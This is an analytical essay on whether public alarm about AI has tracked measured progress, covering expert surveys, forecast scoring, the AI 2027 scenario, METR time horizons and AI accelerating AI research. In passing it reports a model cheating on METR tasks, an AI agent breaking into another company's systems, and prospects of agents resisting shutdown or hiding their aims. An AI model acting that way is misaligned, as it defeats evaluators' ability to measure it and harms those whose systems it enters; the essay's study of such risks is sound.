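The AI studies measured opinions minutes after a single warning, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Georgiadis did not follow up with her participants, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last. In YouGov's polls, worry about extinction fell during 2024 even though warnings continued steadily, so either the effect of each warning fades or something else outweighed it. The audience for new warnings has also changed. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness is rising faster than in the previous two years. If the Harvard pattern is general, people who already know the argument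 will change their opinions less when they hear it again.

The best evidence on long exposure to warnings comes from the war in Ukraine. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. At first people sought shelter quickly, but their response weakened over time. It was weakest when they had lived under a state of emergency for a long time, which suggests fatigue. Neither inaccurate alerts nor better ways of sheltering explained the decline. The researchers estimate that people's response to the alerts still prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties.

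Unlike the cry-wolf effect, fatigue can set in even when the warnings are right. If the public stops reacting to warnings about AI, that alone won't show that people have decided the warnings are false.

The Ukrainian study also recorded people's actions, which the AI studies hardly measure. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes, but their article focuses on beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would move people to act but didn't check whether anyone did. People warned about AI have no equivalent of an air-raid shelter to go to, so researchers would have to measure some other action, such as donating or calling a legislator's office, and keep measuring it for months after the warning.

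## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

The AI company employees who agreed with Jacob Coxon in September 2026 chose to speak up, so their views may not be typical of AI researchers. Surveys that invite everyone who has published at certain leading conferences are more representative. They also include predictions for specific dates, which anyone can check later.

### What AI researchers expect

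The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It asked when machines working without help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Who took part | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Researchers from a list of 1,634 | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted | 2027 | 2047 |

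The dates come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The size of the 2016 list comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and the number of respondents in 2022 comes from *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024).

The 50% date moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this seems to have had little effect on the answers. A 2019 survey by another team, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), is consistent with the small change before 2022. Its respondents gave 2060 as the 50% date for a slightly easier target, doing almost all economically relevant tasks.

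The trend is more trustworthy than the dates. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to give probabilities for fixed years, and the other half to give years for fixed probabilities. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates is probably real.

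The survey by Grace and colleagues gave a forecast of 2047 for automating every task, but 2116 for automating every occupation. The two dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks, and nobody knows why they are 69 years apart.

#### The chance of extinction hardly moved

| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Average, 2022 | Average, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
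| People's inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | not asked | 5% | not asked | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of AI is extremely bad, for example extinction | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. In the 2019 survey, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%.

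Loss of control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the second row should be lower than the first, but it is higher. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine, as it seems to have done in YouGov's polls. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. A median of 5% is good evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but it does little to show whether the chance is 1%, 5% or 20%.

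Researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI 13 years earlier but did not become more worried about extinction. Their views on an intelligence explosion hardly changed either. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for one was broadly correct. The argument is that if AI did nearly all research, the resulting feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

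The December 2024 survey shows how badly experts could misjudge AI progress. The median forecast among its more than 1,000 respondents was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September, about 28 years before the median forecast.

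### Where researchers and the public disagree

The public's estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are close to those of AI researchers. The 500 people in Alexia Georgiadis's study gave an average chance of 13.5% within a century before reading or watching any of the study's material, and AI researchers gave 14.4%. The researchers' question also included permanent disempowerment, so the match is partly luck.

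Attendees at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event were far more worried than either group. Their median at the start was 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to self-selection.

Researchers and the public disagree much more about AI's benefits and speed. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, whereas in April 2026 only 31% of Americans expected AI to affect society positively. When asked what pace would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38% of researchers chose faster progress, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. Three years later, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The researchers might answer differently now, because they replied before any agent had broken into another company's systems.

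More than half of the researchers also thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. That may well be true of some concerns, but many of the same researchers gave extinction a probability that would be alarming in any other industry, so a layperson could understand their research and still be frightened.

### How to score a prediction

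Probability forecasts can be partly right, so scoring them requires more than counting hits and misses. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

In 2022 a group of skilled forecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025 at 2.3%. A group of experts put it at 8.6%. AI did reach that standard, so the forecasters' Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, was (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts' was 0.84, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Had AI failed, the scores would have been about 0.0005 and 0.007. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because someone who gives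 many unrelated events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 of them to happen.

These forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with results for 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

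| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both groups would have done much better by guessing 50% on every question. But all four questions depend on how fast language models improved, so a single mistake about that could have caused the errors on all of them.

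Across all 38 questions, the experts lost their advantage and were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists expect their own subject to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon capture.

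Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend.

#### Did forecasters learn from the surprise?

Many forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In August 2025 Todd joined a later panel run by the same institute and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected AI to have a time horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

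Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, had the same trouble. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) that her January 2026 forecast of that year's time horizon already looked clearly too low by early March.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. A survey covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* asked people to predict AI results for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software test, but it scored 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

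### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of the future. He discussed how its predictions turned out with an interviewer in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He correctly expected developers to turn text predictors into chatbots, then into systems that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then into groups of agents that check one another's work. He also expected revenue in 2023 to cover training runs that cost more than $100 million, and AI assistants to become popular in 2026. He guessed that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots by then, an estimate he now considers too low.

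Kokotajlo's most alarming prediction for those years failed. He thought AI propaganda would surge, and that censorship and personalized feeds would eventually split the internet into separate versions for rival political camps. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", although he isn't sure how much propaganda goes unnoticed. OpenAI had made a similar mistake about GPT-2 in 2019. Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that American restrictions on chip exports to China came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted.

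#### Grading AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method with more people and more numbers. They described 2027 as the single most likely year for AI of this kind, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Because the scenario runs ahead of those estimates, a fair grader shouldn't treat every month in it as a confident forecast.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress on things that could be measured was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

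| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and had to make choices that affected the result. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven were about computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. Progress on METR's time horizon matched one version of the forecast almost exactly, but was only 66% as fast as in a graph the project had published with an error in it. One of the project's authors explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts, an outside review, that a very low mark for AI's contribution to research came mostly from revising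 the starting estimate. To its credit, the project chose an unflattering overall figure and published its calculations.

Todd reports that the estimate later rose to between 70% and 90%. The team's expected dates moved later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little change to the forecasts.

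METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they now expect 2027 to bring AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers.

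Zvi Mowshowitz, who is usually on the alarmed side, puts the chance of that in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies first described their own progress (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). That criticism is fair to the AI Futures Project, whose members had warned of this kind of acceleration and were still surprised when it came.

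The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technical ones. In it, China merges its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the leading Chinese companies still compete. In a review after one year, FutureSearch compared a passage about a lab pushing out "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027 with the US government's attempt to bar Anthropic from federal contracts. The motive was similar, but a government blacklisting a company is a different event from a lab firing its own staff. Graders can easily give too much credit for such resemblances.

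### Alarmed predictions that failed or came late

Several of the people who warn about AI have also made confident predictions that didn't come true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by August and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
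- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Of the five forecasts, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. Five are too few for a success rate, and the website is meant to collect the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most. How Altman's forecast is judged also depends on what counts as joining the workforce. The AI Futures Project called its own description of coding agents behaving more like employees in 2025 "fairly accurate".

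Some of these predictions may have missed because progress came later than expected. Todd found that the people who were too optimistic about recent progress were mainly AI company leaders, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. A year's delay matters a great deal to a student who gave up radiology, but little to someone deciding whether AI will be dangerous in the 2030s.

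Other forecasts by people alarmed about AI progress are still unresolved. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reviews an influential 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. It finds some of his claims wrong and AI revenue behind his forecast, but it was published too early to judge his prediction that models would do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

#### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Matt Shumer's essay told workers to prepare immediately. Three studies from 2026 offer some support for worries about young workers but very little for forecasts of rapid, widespread job loss.

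*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford University, August 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

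Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that AI hardly affects, so a weak market for beginners may explain part of the apparent effect of AI. The Stanford gap is harder to explain that way, because it is between workers more exposed to AI and others. But a gap can open when one group grows more slowly, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19% of those jobs.

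Employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, which would produce roughly the French pattern. The studies are therefore evidence against claims that mass unemployment would already have arrived, but they don't rule out its arriving later. Todd made several technical forecasts that were too cautious, but correctly expected no large effect on employment by now.

### A sceptic's record

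Ed Zitron, a writer who regards the AI boom as a bubble, has a much worse record of predicting AI progress. The engineer Dan Luu reviewed it in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Bregman counts 26 scored predictions, all but one wrong.

Zitron wrote in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. He thought Google's target of 500 million users for Gemini was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive deserved to lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025.

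Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without requesting good or bad ones, and then read the posts it linked to. He left out claims that nobody could check or that were almost certain to be true. One was Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A hostile reviewer on Reddit had scored it as a failure, although OpenAI did raise the money, so Luu's exclusions didn't all go against Zitron. Luu expects his review to contain errors and corrected one after publication.

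Zitron didn't attach probabilities to his predictions, so calculating a Brier score requires an assumption about how confident he was. If he was 99% sure of each, his average score is (25 × 0.99² + 0.01²) / 26 ≈ 0.94. If he was only 60% sure, it is about 0.35. Both are worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by always saying 50%, so he did badly even if his tone overstated his confidence.

The 25 errors are not independent pieces of evidence. Luu found Zitron repetitive, and many of the predictions restate one belief, that AI had stopped improving and its business would soon fail. Bregman credits the successful forecasters with "one spectacularly successful bet", that progress would continue exponentially. Both records therefore largely reflect who was right about a single question.

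### Whom to score

Bregman argues that people should listen when the experts who sound insane predict catastrophe, because those experts have been right, while the ones who sound reasonable have been wrong for ten years.

He compares one of the most successful alarmed forecasters with one of the least successful sceptics, and choosing different people could produce the opposite result. Luu also reviewed Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who has long predicted extremely fast progress. Kurzweil's admirers say a set of his predictions was 86% accurate, but Luu found 7%.

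A fair comparison of forecasters requires choosing them before anyone knows who was right. Luu's *Futurist predictions* came closer to this by drawing its subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found them generally wrong. The 2022 tournament met this standard because its participants signed up before the events they were predicting.

Luck is another problem. If hundreds of people write detailed stories about the future, one of them will probably look prophetic, and Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right. *AI 2027* is better evidence of skill because he was already known for his first scenario when the second came out. Anyone could have picked him as a forecaster before knowing how *AI 2027* would turn out, and its technical predictions were roughly right.

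Bregman overstates that success when he writes that the world is five months ahead of the scenario. The five months refer only to how much AI is speeding up its own development, and many of the scenario's other measures were behind schedule when its authors graded them.

### From capability to catastrophe

Even a perfect record of predicting AI capabilities wouldn't establish that catastrophe is coming. Suppose someone thinks extremely powerful AI has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of causing catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. If good forecasters persuade that person to raise the first figure to 90%, the overall chance becomes 18%. The forecasters' record justifies tripling the estimate, but it is little help in judging whether the 20% should have been 2% or 60%.

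Bregman's argument therefore works well against a sceptic like Zitron, who was relaxed because he thought AI had stopped improving, but not against someone who expected rapid progress and thinks people will keep AI under control. Company leaders predicted recent progress as well as almost anybody, and effective accelerationists also bet on powerful AI. Many of them expect enormous benefits, so readers who trust whoever was right about capability would have to believe both them and the people raising the alarm.

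In a direct test of whether good forecasters worry more, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This equally weakens both Bregman's case and the opposite claim that the best forecasters are the least worried. However, the accuracy scores combined AI with subjects such as bioweapons and hydrogen, so skill at predicting AI in particular might still be related to risk estimates.

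Another warning comes from Nardo (2026), who is sympathetic to the forecasters. *Forecasting alpha is running out* reviews Kokotajlo's predictions and finds that the technical ones mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly failed. People predicted capability well by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, but that method can't predict whether the United States and China will negotiate or how voters will react to an accident. Whether dangerous AI leads to catastrophe depends partly on those things.

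But loss of control is partly a technical question, and Nardo thinks the same people also did well at predicting failures of alignment. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly predicted that researchers would build situations in which AI could benefit from treachery and then argue about the confusing results. The Hugging Face break-in also supported the warners' view. Their record therefore deserves some weight on questions beyond capability, but much less on whether misbehaving agents would lead to human extinction, since nobody has seen that happen.

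Bregman's critics sometimes address none of this. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds it absurd to predict armageddon and then recommend calling a senator. That may be a good objection to the advice, but it isn't evidence against the prediction.

#### Forecasts that nobody can score

Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, in which case the first gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the second gets 0.000001. The second score is lower, and therefore better, but both forecasters thought survival was likely, so survival favours the 0.1% estimate by only 0.999 to 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1.

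Weather forecasters can build a record by predicting rain many times, but nobody can build one for predicting extinction, which can happen only once. Other things being equal, each year without a catastrophe should make people slightly less worried. But the models also change every year, and surviving weak ones is little evidence about the danger of strong ones.

Researchers can score predictions about the steps that should come first, such as agents resisting shutdown or hiding their aims. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

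## Alarm set against measured AI progress

The most accurate forecasters mostly extended straight lines on graphs of AI progress. The same graphs can help show whether public alarm rose when the models improved. But each graph covers only part of what AI can do, and by mid-2026 very few of the tasks behind the most famous one were still hard for AI.

### Measures of capability

METR's time horizon comes from a curve of roughly this form:

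P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that a model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is 50%. β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

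Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it covers more subjects than the time horizon does. Its points have no everyday meaning, so a ten-point rise shows that models have improved but not what they can now do.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 150.0 |
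| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | 149.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 155.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 161.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | – |

The index scores come from Epoch AI. The horizons for the two Opus models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row is third-hand, since Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays it from The Information.

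The two measures can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 had more than twice GPT-5's time horizon but a slightly lower index score. The horizon mostly reflects software work, where Anthropic's models are strong. Someone who followed only one measure in late 2025 could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about AI in general.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year, as *METR Time Horizons* notes. With its larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of about 89 days since the start of 2024, less than half the 196 days it found for the whole period since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) used the older tasks and put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Growth sped up on both sets of tasks, but the speedup began at different times.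 According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

#### Where the measures break down

A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This difference may have exaggerated progress before o3, but it can't explain the growth since then, because o3's time horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

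Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and the error range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

METR doesn't consider any of its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon reliable, because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 11 to 270 hours would take about 20 months.

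Harder tests help only for a while. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on the second version. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted. A third version appeared in March 2026, when the best models scored under 1% on it. In November, Astra scored 70.3% on the third version with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

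These increases are real, but they are steep partly because the designers choose puzzles that people can solve and current AI can't, so scores on every new version start near zero. AI that improved steadily could still go from almost no correct answers to nearly all of them within a year or two.

### Concern and capability over three intervals

The first two intervals in the table below use Pew's question about AI in daily life. The third uses the closest repeated question, Quinnipiac's on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's own lives, although its earlier reading is from March, not June. The capability columns use METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

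| Interval | Change in concern | Doublings of the time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2023 | 38% to 52% (+14 points) | 231 days / 131 = 1.8 | 3.4 times |
| August 2023 to June 2026 | 52% to 52% (0) | 1,057 days / 131 = 8.1 | About 270 times |
| June to late September 2026 | 55% to 53% (−2) | 95 days / 131 = 0.7 | 1.7 times |

Almost all the increase in concern came in an interval when the time horizon doubled less than twice, and concern did not rise over the next eight doublings. The exact growth rate makes little difference, because even at METR's slower long-run rate the horizon would still have grown about 40 times in the middle interval.

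Concern and AI capability both rose from 2019 to 2026, so their levels are correlated. This is only weak evidence that alarm tracked progress, because any two quantities that rise over the same period would be correlated.

Three intervals are too few to establish a correlation between changes in concern and changes in capability. They can be ranked in six ways, so the rankings for concern and capability would match by chance one time in six. The correlation between the changes in the table is about −0.3, but it would be −0.9 if concern had risen ten points in the last interval instead of falling by two. With three observations, a correlation has to be beyond ±0.997 to pass the usual 5% test.

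That ten-point rise is plausible. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, so asking a different question could have completely changed the last row.

The table assumes that capability grows at a constant rate, and a constant rate can't explain why concern jumped in one year and stayed flat for the next three. A useful comparison would need both frequent polls with the same question and a measure of capability precise enough to show when progress sped up or slowed down.

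### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three flat years

ChatGPT widened access to AI more than it improved AI's capabilities. OpenAI built it on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, and developers could already pay to use close relatives of that model. ChatGPT added a free website, a chat window and training that made the answers more helpful. Press attention grew out of proportion to these technical changes, with headlines about AI increasing fivefold over the next six months in the ten newspapers that Sanguinetti and Palomo studied.

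But the rise in concern between December 2022 and August 2023 is a less clear mismatch, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. People who became worried that spring might have been reacting to an unusually large advance, even if they had first heard of AI through ChatGPT.

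GPT-4's long lead also complicates the claim that alarm fell in 2024 while the models kept improving. Concern about extinction fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, but for about the first year of that decline, no company had beaten GPT-4 on the index. People who noticed only new records might well have become less worried.

That explanation works less well for the months that followed. Concern was still only 37% in March 2025, although OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December. The version it released in April scored 18 points higher on the index than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and by June concern was back to 43%. People may respond to models they can use and ignore announcements, but the scenario *AI 2027* also came out that April, and a single rise isn't enough to separate its effect from that of o3's release.

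#### Why didn't concern keep rising?

Alarm may have stayed flat after its 2023 jump because people already expected the progress that followed. Someone who decided in 2023 that AI would become dangerous has no reason to worry more each time it improves on schedule. Only a surprise should change that person's mind. If the jump was a reaction to where AI was heading, the flat years after it aren't a failure to track progress.

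But AI progress surprised people, including many professional forecasters. If the forecasters underestimated it, most of the public probably did too, and concern should have risen again when the models did better than expected.

It seems more likely that most people didn't see the improvement. Chatbots could already write a polite email in 2023, and the ones they write in 2026 are much the same. The largest gains were in long programming jobs, hacking and advanced mathematics, which few people do. Pew's question is also about daily life, where an AI agent with a horizon of a full work week may make no visible difference. Researchers could test this by checking whether programmers, who did see the gains, became more worried than people in other jobs.

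### GPT-5 and the stall that wasn't

Many people expected GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, to be as large a leap as GPT-4 had been. They were disappointed, and some concluded that AI progress had stalled.

On METR's measure, the time horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 137 minutes for GPT-5, which was released 113 days later. That is 0.57 of a doubling, or a rate of one doubling every 197 days. This is almost exactly the average pace since 2019, so the comparison shows no slowdown or speed-up with GPT-5.

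Correct figures could have supported a claim of either a stall or an acceleration, depending on which earlier model GPT-5 was compared with and at what success rate. Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4, with a horizon of 110 minutes, only 29 days before GPT-5. The horizon was doubling every 92 days when measured from Grok 4. When measured from o3 at the stricter 80% success rate, it rose only from 20 to 25 minutes, a pace at which doubling would take 351 days.

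Epoch AI's index rose from 147.1 for o3 to 150.0 for GPT-5. The plausible ranges for the two scores overlap heavily, so the disappointed users had some reason to think little had changed. That month, Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

One reader of tdo's thread considered GPT-5's 25-minute time horizon at 80% success strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The reader was right that AI would miss that date, but by April 2026 it had passed three hours, about seven times GPT-5's level eight months earlier.

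Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025. By January, Willison (2026) thought that it and GPT-5.2 marked an inflection point, after which models could solve many coding problems that were much harder. That same month, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

Talk of a stall in AI progress doesn't seem to have reassured the public for long, if at all. Concern about extinction and Pew's figure each rose two points between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which is within the margin of error.

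### Did people fear the right things?

The public's strongest fears don't match the areas where AI improved most. Americans worry a great deal about AI producing misleading fakes and replacing jobs, but researchers have found only limited effects on employment so far and few signs that fakes have swung elections. Meanwhile, AI has become very good at finding software flaws, a danger that did not rank near the top in polls.

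People can reasonably worry about harm to themselves rather than benchmark scores. A fall in entry-level hiring could matter more to a 22-year-old than any advance in AI hacking. But public concern was a poor guide to what AI companies would build next.

Insiders were more accurate about what would happen. They warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks, which have since become possible. They also warned that AI would help build better AI, which can now be checked with evidence from inside the companies.

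### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

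The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores could be the better guide. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and extrapolating from 1.4 rather than 1.9 gives a very different forecast.

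METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The first figure matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share.

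Readers can't check the most important evidence because it is redacted. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for a company worried about a race, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

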